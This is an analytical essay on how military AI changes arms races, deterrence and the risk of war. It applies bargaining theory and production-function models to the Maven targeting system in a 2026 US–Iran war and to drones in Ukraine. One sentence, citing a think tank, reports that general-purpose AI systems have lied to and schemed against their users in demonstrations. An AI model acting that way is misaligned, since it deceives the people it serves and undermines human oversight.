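# How military AI changes arms races, deterrence and the risk of war

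## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Military artificial intelligence is the machine-learning software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones, plan supply, and attack or defend computer networks. Governments buy it to make their forces stronger, and it may well do that, but its effect on the chance of war is harder to determine. A stronger army can frighten a rival into concessions, tempt its own government into a fight, or set off a build-up on the other side that leaves both about where they started. So better AI may make war more likely, less likely or neither, and the quality of the software alone does not determine which.

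The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows that striking targets quickly does not guarantee that a country achieves what it went to war for. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who credited the software with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Yet in June the historian Max Boot judged, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?*, that Washington had stopped fighting without changing the regime, destroying Iran's nuclear and missile programmes or ending its support for armed groups abroad. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz with drones, missiles and mines, and in Boot's account the Americans had to bargain to reopen it. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* disagrees, arguing that Tehran is still losing in the long term. The outcome was still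 unsettled in August, when the deadline for a fuller agreement passed without one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. Nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven, so it is poor evidence about what the software caused.

### What the software does

Maven, made by the company Palantir, is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, sorts or recommends targets and plans for human commanders. It merges data streams and intelligence that were once kept in separate systems, which shortens the process of choosing what to hit. Harper reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

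Drones are the other familiar use of military AI. According to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that carry an autonomous guidance system. Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellite signals, and some of its designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator.

Supply planning gets less attention and seems to be further behind. Stanley said the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but not good at connecting its logistics data, from procurement onward, for a war lasting months. Progress in cyber operations has been fast. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) uses cyber operations as its example of "spiky" AI, meaning extraordinary ability in a narrow area. The OpenAI paper draws on interviews with senior national security figures. Pruet and colleagues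 suspect that the largest effects on security will instead come from general models that speed up science, including research on detecting submarines.

### Arms races, deterrence and crises

An arms race is a build-up in which each of two states adds to its forces because the other does. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, by threatening to punish the act or by making it unlikely to succeed. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Without it, a state may launch a pre-emptive attack, meaning one it starts because it expects to be attacked very soon. In a preventive war, the attacker fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

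Arms races and incentives to strike first are separate problems, although people often discuss both under the word "stability". Two states can race for decades without a crisis, while states with small, steady military budgets can have weapons so vulnerable to attack that whoever shoots first wins.

### Why a peaceful deal normally exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight at all when war harms both sides. His statement of the puzzle is now standard in international relations. Fighting kills people and uses up money and equipment, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Before a war, then, there should be a set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, which political scientists call the bargaining range.

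The most common explanation of war, that one side expected to gain from it, is therefore inadequate. Even if one side did expect to gain, there was still a deal that both sides would have preferred to the war. To explain the war, we have to identify what kept them from finding that deal or trusting it.

The argument assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, even if neither knows it, that leaders don't love gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon points out that governments can pay each other or trade one issue against another, which makes the last assumption less doubtful for things like a throne or a holy city. President McKinley, for example, explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker and sets aside the case in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war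 while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks that case is very important in practice. This omission is serious for military AI, because replacing soldiers with machines changes who bears those losses.

Within those limits, Fearon finds two good reasons why rational states might still fight. One is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Resolve is how much loss a state will accept over the matter in dispute. The two governments can't solve the problem just by telling each other what they know, because each gets better terms by looking stronger than it is, so neither can trust the other's word. If both end up sure of winning, each will hold out for most of what is in dispute, and no division can satisfy them both.

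AI makes this worse because many plans for using it depend on stealth, speed and surprise, as the political scientist Jon Lindsay observes (Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*). A state that reveals such a capability to frighten its rival also helps the rival counter it. The state therefore has reason to keep the capability secret, but a rival that doesn't know about it won't be deterred by it.

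Two general staffs might also disagree about who would win even when they have the same information. On a strict view of rationality, they should reach the same estimate. Fearon allows that real staffs might not, because war is complicated, but he classes that as a limit on human reasoning and leaves it outside his theory. With a technology this new, that limit probably deserves as much weight as secrecy, because two staffs could read the same reports about the same drones and honestly come to opposite conclusions.

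The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Suppose a state's AI programme will make it much stronger in five years. It would promise not to use that strength to demand more, since it does not want its neighbour to attack while it is still weak. But no court can hold it to the promise, and the neighbour knows that. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to commit, not from the shift in power itself. If the rising state could bind itself, it could always offer its neighbour terms better than war.

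### Four quantities that AI can change

The simplest version of this theory has four variables, which Lindsay discusses in turn: each side's chance of winning, the cost of war, what each side demands, and how uncertain the two sides are about the other three.

If AI raises one state's chance of winning a war and its rival knows this, the rival should concede more in negotiations instead of fighting. War then becomes less likely and successful coercion more likely. If the rival does not know, it refuses terms that it ought to accept, and the same military improvement makes war more likely.

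Military AI can raise or lower the losses a state expects from war. Machines that replace soldiers lower them, and if that happens on both sides, the range of deals both would accept instead of fighting shrinks. That range widens when machines destroy enemy forces more efficiently, because whoever faces them expects to lose more. Both sides in Ukraine have made heavy use of drones that do this, which has contributed to a war of attrition.

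Demands are easier to overlook. If chips, data and skilled people are sources of military power, states have reason to quarrel over them. Lindsay's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, whose factories may make Taiwan matter more to the United States.

From this he concludes that the effect of AI on national security is indeterminate. That seems right about AI in general, but it is too pessimistic about particular cases. If analysts know which of the four quantities a given system changes, for whom, by roughly how much and whether the other side can see it, they can often use the theory to predict its effect, though getting those facts is most of the work.

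### Two meanings of "complement"

Economists use one word for two ideas that matter here, and arguments about military AI slide easily from one to the other.

The first idea is that, within a single army, some inputs to military strength, such as AI and missiles, are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. AI that quickly produces accurate lists of targets makes missiles more valuable, but it is of little use to a force that has none left. American forces fired more than a thousand Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran, by the Council on Foreign Relations' account, and rebuilding the stocks of advanced missiles that the war used up could take as long as six years. The officials whom Harper quotes were worried about inputs that complement AI. Stanley named supply chains, and James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, named secure computing power, because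 the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. People and habits are complements too. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the institution absorbs it.

The second idea is the difference between strategic complements and strategic substitutes. Two states' moves are strategic complements if one state doing more makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Suppose one state buys drones to guard its border. It cannot commit to using them only there, so its neighbour feels less safe and buys drones too, which makes the purchases strategic complements. They would be strategic substitutes if the neighbour instead decided it could not keep up and moved money from drones to something else.

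If AI makes a state's missiles more useful, that state has a reason to buy more of them, but its rival won't necessarily do the same. The rival might match the purchase, give up the race, or spend the money on hiding and scattering the forces it already has. Its choice depends on its budget, what it stands to lose and how much another unit of effort would improve its odds, none of which can be learned by studying only the first state's army. Two states can also race intensely with old-fashioned forces whose parts do very little to make one another more useful.

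### States A and B

The numerical examples from here on use two imaginary states, A and B. They dispute a prize worth 100, say a strip of territory that they can divide in any proportion. They start with the same forces and budgets, and neither has military AI. Each would win a war with probability one half and would suffer losses equivalent to 20 either way. Both know all of this.

The figures come from Fearon, who used them for two players splitting $100. Fighting is worth 30 to each side, so both do much better with an even split, and many uneven splits are also better for both than fighting. "Cost" here means the cost of war relative to the stakes. It therefore also reflects resolve, since a state that cares little about the strip has a high cost even if the war would do it hardly any damage.

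A and B currently have no reason to fight. For that to change, A must acquire AI, B must wrongly believe that A has it, or both must see that A will have it in a few years and B will not.

### Where the questions came from

Economists took up the subject as a group only recently. In September 2024 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held a conference in Toronto on how AI might affect economies, their governance and the relative power of nations. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the book that followed, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues describe a section on military power with three contributions. In the first, the security analyst Paul Scharre set out four "battlegrounds" on which countries compete in military AI: data, hardware, talent and institutions. Gross noted in a commentary that all four are economic resources. In the third, Lindsay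 considers what these resources are for.

The editors chose to make no policy recommendations, but they raise several open questions. They ask how extra investment in each of the four battlegrounds turns into military effectiveness and bargaining power, and what civilian research loses when governments draw talent into defence. They also ask how secrecy about AI capabilities affects arms races and the probability of pre-emptive strikes, and what evidence could show that military spending on AI causes escalation or prevents it. The last question may be the hardest, since wars between well-armed states are rare and each has many causes. More than a year later, Pruet and colleagues asked their interviewees about the wider subject, and none expressed confidence in predicting how it would turn out.

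An analyst can work through a particular case in order. The analyst first describes the force and what AI is combined with, then measures what AI has added in recent wars and compares large numbers of cheap weapons with small numbers of expensive ones. The next step is to examine how the rival's spending responds, and who in each country pays for a war and who decides on one. The analyst needs these answers before asking whether threats backed by AI deter, whether a coming advantage could lead to preventive war, and whether a crisis could lead to a first strike. Limits that both sides could keep come last because they depend on all the earlier answers.

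## Describing how AI, data, people and weapons combine

To measure what AI adds to an army, an analyst first has to describe how the army turns its inputs into strength. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, is the best-known attempt to do this for AI. It divides any decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction is used in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from the information at hand, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. Software can estimate the chance that a truck is carrying ammunition, but someone has to decide how bad it would be to hit the truck if it were carrying refugees.

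Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make data and judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war, or at least scarcer than in business. They conclude that armies relying on AI will depend more on their people. Similarly, when satellites and sensors took over much of the work of collecting information, armies needed bigger headquarters and better-educated staff to make sense of it.

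### Why prediction is worth little without judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) formalize this argument in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. The decision-maker needs time and thought to work out the risky action's payoff in each state, whereas most models of this kind assume the decision-maker already knows it.

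For example, suppose a commander sees a convoy that is equally likely to belong to the enemy's regular army or to a local militia. Holding fire is worth 0. Whichever group it is, attacking is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, depending on things the commander has not yet thought through, such as whether hitting the militia would bring it into the war. Software that identifies the convoy perfectly is worth nothing by itself, because the commander still doesn't know whether attacking that group would help.

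Suppose the commander thinks both cases through but has no software. Attacking is clearly right only if it would help in both cases, which happens one time in four, so the thinking is worth 0.25 on average. A commander with both the software and the thinking attacks whenever it would help against the group that is actually there, which happens half the time and is worth 0.5. The software therefore adds 0.25 for a commander who has done the thinking and nothing for one who hasn't.

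Agrawal and his co-authors find that prediction and judgment are complements only if judgment is not too difficult. This condition deserves more attention in the military debate, because judgment in war can be extremely difficult. If working out what an attack would achieve takes longer than the commander has, nobody will do it, and better target identification won't help much. The formal result therefore seems to support the military argument better for routine targeting than for strategy.

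### Where data and judgment are scarce

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how clearly people can state what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Machines are risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

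The top-right case is the dangerous one. An army can tell a weapon exactly what to destroy but have too few examples for the weapon to recognise the target reliably, so it may fire on civilians or on its own side.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) takes an older example from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write software for it that would work the first time. The programmers had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. They also couldn't test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

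Simulation partly makes up for the shortage of wartime data. By 2024 the self-driving car company Waymo had logged about 10 million driverless miles on roads and 20 billion in simulation, according to *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024). But an enemy would adapt to defeat military software, whereas other road users don't try to defeat Waymo's. A long war against the same opponent helps more. In Iraq in 2007 the US National Security Agency began combining intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, and processing them inside the country. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that this cut the time needed to get information to soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Data is therefore probably scarcest at the start of a war, when leaders most want to know how well their software will work. Despite the improvement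 in Iraq, Grossman, a data scientist, and Goldman, a strategist at the agency, call the lack of good data a fundamental limitation in warfighting.

### Four inputs that have to work together

Scharre's four battlegrounds are data, hardware, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms, although machine learning needs them, because researchers publish them openly and nobody can keep them to themselves for long. He thinks people overrate data, since both China and the United States have plenty, and underrate hardware. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) uses nearly the same list, with governance in place of institutions.

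Institutions are the vaguest item, but they can determine whether an army can use a model at all. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required military AI contracts to let the government use models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the administration designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk", as Stephen Weymouth recounts in Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics*. The models existed and the Pentagon could afford them, but there was no agreement about their use.

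In *Comment on Scharre*, the economist Daniel Gross accepts the four inputs but doubts that having them is enough. He applies an idea from the study of business strategy, that resources give a firm an advantage only when it makes them work together. Militaries find this hard. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both tried to link many vehicles, sensors and weapons into one system, and both failed because they were too complex.

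In British air defence during the Second World War, the parts worked well together. Radar located German bombers, and controllers used a simple rule called the Tizzy angle to plot a course for the fighters. Grossman and Goldman write that the rule raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. The rule needed radar to be of any use, and radar would have achieved much less without a rule that worked in minutes and a command system to pass on the result.

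For the same reason, an army may not need the best model. Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialised models found some of the security flaws that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model found in spring 2026. They think understanding the data and getting an adequate model into use matter more. Projects often fail well before model quality becomes the problem, because the data is poor, the computers are inadequate, or the model never leaves the laboratory.

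### Why the effects come late and spread widely

If AI needs so many other things, its effects should take time. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine instead of to any particular weapon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) tests this comparison by studying how electricity affected armies. It calls electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings most of its benefits after people have changed other things to suit it. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which meant rebuilding the factory. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s.

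Armed forces were about as slow to adopt electrical technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to do so fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Armies got better communications, searchlights, centrally aimed guns and factories that could mass-produce weapons, rather than the electric death rays that popular writers expected. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building them at a rate of 30,000 a year four years later.

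Ding and Dafoe also argue that such a technology favours armies with a strong civilian industry behind them. Horowitz had raised the opposite possibility, that AI developed for commercial customers would spread quickly between armies and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is Russia, whose navy pioneered radio jamming in 1904 but whose electrical industry was weak. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could follow Russian messages and marching orders. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness is a poor explanation for its failure with electricity.

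This is only one case, as they acknowledge. If it applies more widely, countries with large civilian AI industries have a lasting advantage. According to *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the think tank CSIS, the big technology firms invested far more in AI infrastructure in 2025 than most states spend on national security.

Ding and Dafoe suggest, by analogy with electricity, that AI may not have its full effect on armies until around the 2050s. That estimate now looks too late. Maven's users doubled in eight months, far faster than radio spread through any navy. Unlike electricity, language models can also do some of the work of installing themselves, because they can write the software that connects systems to one another. But an army can give many people access to AI without reorganising itself. Ding and Dafoe are probably right that armies reorganise after they get the tools, and that much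 of the gain comes with reorganisation.

### A formula for combining force and AI

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace one another:

M = [aF^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r)

M is military strength, F is conventional force (ships, guns, missiles and their crews), and I is the AI-and-data layer, which turns information into targets and plans. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much F counts relative to I, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures this ease, equals 1/(1 − r). When it is below 1, the scarce input limits military strength. When it is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes F^a × I^(1−a).

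Suppose states A and B both start with F = I = 1 and a = 0.5, which gives M = 1. Neither has AI yet, but I is above zero because staff officers with maps and radios also turn information into plans. A then buys AI that multiplies I by ten and leaves F unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and M = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), which is 1.8. At this elasticity, M stays below 2 however good the AI becomes, because the 0.5/1 from conventional force remains in the sum. The same AI raises M to 3.2 (the square root of 10) with an elasticity of 1, and to 4.3 with an elasticity of 2.

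AI may also get cheaper, which could change how A divides its budget. Suppose a unit of F and a unit of I cost the same at first, so A spends half its budget on each. The price of I then falls to a quarter of its original level. If A keeps its budget fixed and buys as much strength as it can, the share it spends on I is p^(1−s)/(1 + p^(1−s)), where p is the new price of I relative to F and s is the elasticity.

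| Elasticity | M after a tenfold rise in I | Share of budget on I after its price falls to a quarter | F after the price fall | M after the price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 33% | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 80% | 0.40 | 2.5 |

All these numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real army, but they show that cheaper AI can increase spending on conventional forces. At an elasticity of 0.5, A responds to cheaper AI by buying a third more ships and missiles, while at an elasticity of 2 it cuts them by 60%.

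Cheaper AI can make missiles more useful without leading an army to buy more of them. In this formula, more I makes an extra unit of F more useful at every elasticity in the table. Even at an elasticity of 2, the tenfold rise in I roughly doubles the strength that another unit of F adds. But when I gets cheaper at that elasticity, money spent on I adds more strength than the same amount spent on F until A has moved most of its budget to I. Cheaper AI shifts spending towards missiles only if the elasticity is below 1.

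### The case for substitution

There is good evidence for a high elasticity in some tasks. Guided munitions let smaller forces hit targets that once took area bombing, so information has already replaced mass on a large scale. Software is now replacing people too. In Ukraine in 2024, Scharre watched a drone pilot lock onto a target and take his hands off the controls. The drone then flew into the target on its own. The developer was "essentially a guy in his garage", and the software only had to keep a patch of pixels in the centre of the picture. Jamming could not stop the drone on this last stretch because it no longer needed a radio link. Grossman and Goldman write that the American company Auterion and the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone have since teamed up to mass-produce drones with similar software. Gross expects AI to replace people most fully in coordinating huge numbers of cheap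 drones.

In these examples the software replaces the pilot, but someone still has to build the drone and its warhead. AI can therefore substitute for the crews in F while making the hardware in F more valuable, and a single elasticity for all conventional force hides that difference. An analyst who wants to know how many soldiers a state would lose should separate crews from hardware. The elasticity also depends on the time horizon. A low elasticity is the safer assumption for next year's army, which has to fit AI into the units it already has. Over twenty years an army can redesign itself, so a higher elasticity becomes plausible.

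### Whether the judgment argument survives the models of 2026

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about software that classified and forecast, and in their account people still supplied the judgment. The 2018 model was built on the same assumption, because AI could work out what a person values only in simple experiments in closed environments. In remarks published by Georgia Tech (2022), Lindsay wondered when judgment would be automated, or whether parts of it could not be.

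Some judgment has now been automated. Developers train language models on people's ratings of different answers, which is a way to learn what people value, and a model given a commander's written orders can rank options by how well they fit those orders. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes AI systems that select which data matter, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders. A commander who picks from three options produced by such a system has left part of the judgment to it. Grossman and Goldman go further and describe agentic systems, which pursue goals and make decisions without human input.

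Lindsay applied a more detailed test in a 2023 article. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had listed eight conditions under which machine learning suits a task, and Lindsay found that war rarely meets them. One is that the task should not require long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense. Current models can do a great deal of such reasoning, so this is no longer much of an obstacle. Three of the other conditions are still hard to meet: many recorded examples of right answers, clear feedback on success, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. The problem can change quickly in war because an enemy that learns what the software looks for will change its own appearance.

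New models have also created new problems that people have to catch. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that general-purpose systems fail in unfamiliar ways, that opponents can hack or manipulate them, and that in demonstrations they have lied to and schemed against their users.

So the claim that judgment belongs entirely to people no longer holds, but the economic argument behind it still does, as long as analysts update the list of what is scarce. Armies still lack fresh data about the particular enemy they face and people who can tell when a model is wrong. They also need someone with the authority to choose the aims of a war and answer for them. Even so, they may well need fewer people overall, with more expertise.

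### Counting the wrong things

Comparisons of military AI often rely on things that are easy to count, such as chips or patents. Suppose the AI layer I is built from computing power and data, combined by the same formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. A country that buys ten times the chips but collects no new data raises I from 1 to 1.8. If the elasticity between I and conventional force is also 0.5, its military strength rises from 1 to only 1.3. Even at an elasticity of 2, it reaches only 1.4. These numbers are again only an illustration, but a tenfold lead in chips can produce a much smaller lead in military strength.

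Patents record who invented a technology, but they may be a poor guide to who can use it. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan sent a delegation to learn about them in 1877. Yet a count of Russian inventions would not have predicted Russia's defeat by Germany at Tannenberg in 1914. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding says that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies through their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the inventions.

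Data are typically specific to one use, as Gross points out, so treating commercial data as military data is another common mistake. China has about half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, and its companies have more data on Chinese faces than anyone else, but as Scharre says, that won't help them train AI fighter pilots. This is somewhat less of a limit for language models, because developers can train a model on ordinary text from the internet and then adapt it to a military task with much less computing. But adapting it still requires examples from that task, which a shopping website or a traffic camera won't supply.

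### What the formula leaves out

Lindsay objects that "military power is not a simple production function." Contracts, courts and currencies keep a business's problems fairly stable, but an army faces an opponent who is trying to make its inputs useless. In the formula, a and r are fixed, but in a war the enemy tries to change them. If B cannot match A's targeting software, it can use decoys, hide among civilians or corrupt the data, and then another unit of I adds less than A calculated. M also leaves out resolve. The United States had far more military strength than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not win decisively in any of those wars.

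The objection is right, so the formula can't be used to forecast who will win a war, but it is still useful for smaller questions. When someone claims that AI will transform an army, an analyst can ask what else the army needs, how much of it there is, and how easily AI could replace it. The formula also shows that the elasticity is the missing fact that matters most. In the example, A either buys a third more conventional force or cuts it by more than half, depending only on the elasticity. An analyst has the best chance of estimating the elasticity for one task at a time, such as finding and hitting enemy artillery, where it is possible to count the missiles and the targets and see which ran out first.

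## Measuring what AI has added in recent wars

To estimate the elasticity from real fighting, an analyst first has to decide what to count as the result. Software speeds up target processing, which means checking possible targets and preparing them for a commander's decision. The number of targets processed per day is therefore the easiest result to connect to AI. But raising that number may do little to help win a war, because an army can process thousands of targets that it can't reach or that aren't worth a missile.

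The number of targets struck depends on aircraft and missiles as well as software. The count also gives a storage shed the same weight as a missile factory, and a force that has run out of valuable targets can keep its count up by hitting worse ones. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) recalls the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties that American aircraft flew in Vietnam, which were a notoriously bad measure of success.

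Cost per effect divides what an attack costs by the damage it does. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the Pentagon should use it when deciding what to buy. His main example is the Russian Lancet, an attack drone that costs a small fraction of the price of the guns and radars it destroys. The result depends heavily on which costs the analyst includes. In a January 2026 attack that Ruzic describes, a separate reconnaissance drone had to find the target first. Lancets that miss also add to the cost, and Russia itself claimed in mid-2024 that 77.7% of them hit.

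Governments fight for territory and concessions, but these also depend on allies, morale and the opponent's resolve, so it is very hard to say how much of a gain or loss came from software. The measures that are easiest to connect to AI are the least useful for judging whether a side is winning, and an analyst who reports only one of them will probably mislead readers.

### Three ways to estimate the formula

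In economics, a military production function is a formula that relates military inputs to results. *The military production function* (Hildebrandt, 1999) analyses three ways to estimate one.

One way to measure AI's contribution is to fit the formula to historical data. Hildebrandt gives an example from the Vietnam War. For AI, an analyst might compare daily strikes with the number of aircraft, the stock of missiles and the version of the software in use. But commanders are likely to send the best software to where the fighting is heaviest, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the software with the effect of heavier fighting.

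Another method is to run a large computer model of military operations with many different inputs and then fit a simple equation to its output. Hildebrandt illustrates this with a model that links the number of maintenance workers to the number of sorties aircraft can fly. Exercises can serve a similar purpose, and the US military has tested Maven in one called Scarlet Dragon since 2020. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, 20 soldiers using the system handled as much targeting work as 2,000 people did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI accounts for only part of this hundredfold gain in labour productivity on one task, since satellites, networks and ordinary computers also improved in those years.

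Hildebrandt's remaining method derives the function from the underlying technology. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of getting through jamming, an 80% chance of then finding the right target and a 50% chance of destroying it. Its overall chance of success is the product of these, 20%. If AI raises the first number to 90%, the drone succeeds 36% of the time, and the warhead becomes the main limit. This method works well for a single weapon, although the enemy can change any of the numbers.

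### What the software did in Iran

Steckler reports that computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to Project Maven then raised it to 5,000. These figures come from one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Steckler took them from an excerpt of Katrina Manson's book on Maven and doesn't say what the official counted as a processed target. The official was not a neutral observer, because the agency also runs part of Maven.

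Claude apparently does not find the targets itself. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes language models as speeding up the steps that lead to a decision. Harding (2026) reports in *AI at war in Iran* that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, claimed that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that a human always made the final choice.

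The total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days has a firmer source, though still an American one. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced it in April (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*). About 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning they appeared only after the aircraft had taken off. Fast software should help most with these. The military could have planned many of the strikes on the other targets, about 9,000 in all, in advance, perhaps before the war.

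The total works out at about 340 strikes a day, or 7% of the 5,000 targets the software could supposedly process. Even the thousand strikes of the first 24 hours were only a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because staff reject some of the targets they process and the 5,000 may include work for other commands. Still, the gap is so large that something other than processing speed probably limited the bombing.

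The pace also fell as the war went on. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days, or roughly 460 a day. That leaves about 7,000 for the other 25 days, or about 280 a day. Presumably the software had not become worse. Crews may have tired, commanders may have been saving missiles, or fewer targets worth hitting may have remained, but we can't tell which from the public figures.

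### Which input was missing

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared in April that the military had achieved every objective, but Steckler concluded in August that faster strikes had not brought strategic success. They disagree partly about which objectives to count. The official objectives were mostly to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, along with a promise that it would never have nuclear weapons. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) found that American forces had badly weakened Iran's military but had not fully achieved some of these aims. The Stimson Center points out that the war then created a more urgent objective, reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

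That had not happened by early December. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but talks then stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 4 December Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and commercial tankers were again under attack, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait, so Iran's control was far from complete. The blockade may still produce concessions, but they would be difficult to credit to targeting software.

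Munitions were not the missing complement that would explain the result. The United States used about half its stock of three important missiles, including the Patriot interceptor, and about a third of several others, including the Tomahawk, but CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* judges that enough remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran. The shortage matters more for a second war, especially one against China, because the stocks will take years to rebuild.

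Judgment about individual targets is harder to assess. Steckler writes that a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, while Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, gives 150 deaths, 120 of them children. Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI, and the military was still investigating it when he wrote. Other evidence gives some reason to worry about how closely people check the software. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." In Maven's early years, more than half of its detections were wrong.

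The best explanation is probably that bombing could not achieve the political aim. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials, but the regime survived. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) lists regime collapse and political surrender among the hopes the war had not fulfilled. Iran could also frighten merchant ships without a conventional navy. Caine reported that US forces had sunk more than 90% of Iran's regular fleet but only half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats. In late November and early December, US forces were still destroying sea drones sent to lay mines. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) argues that Washington had planned carefully for a war of destruction but had no serious plan for one of disruption.

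Better target selection might have helped against Iran. German arms production rose through 1944 despite Allied bombing, but later attacks on oil and transport did have an effect, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. Choosing oil over factories takes judgment about how an enemy's economy works, and producing target lists faster doesn't provide that judgment. Still, it is far from certain that any list of targets would have made Iran give way.

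The failure to win concessions is weak evidence about the elasticity between AI and missiles, because the formula covers only military strength, not how much the other side can endure or what it is being asked to give up. AI may have greatly increased American strength even if the added strength did little to win concessions.

### Drone autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine is a better place to measure AI's contribution to a single weapon, because the task is narrow and both sides repeat it thousands of times a day. Most drones there still have human pilots. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone or block satellite navigation. Scharre found that jamming was causing very high losses in 2024, which gives both armies a reason to want autonomy.

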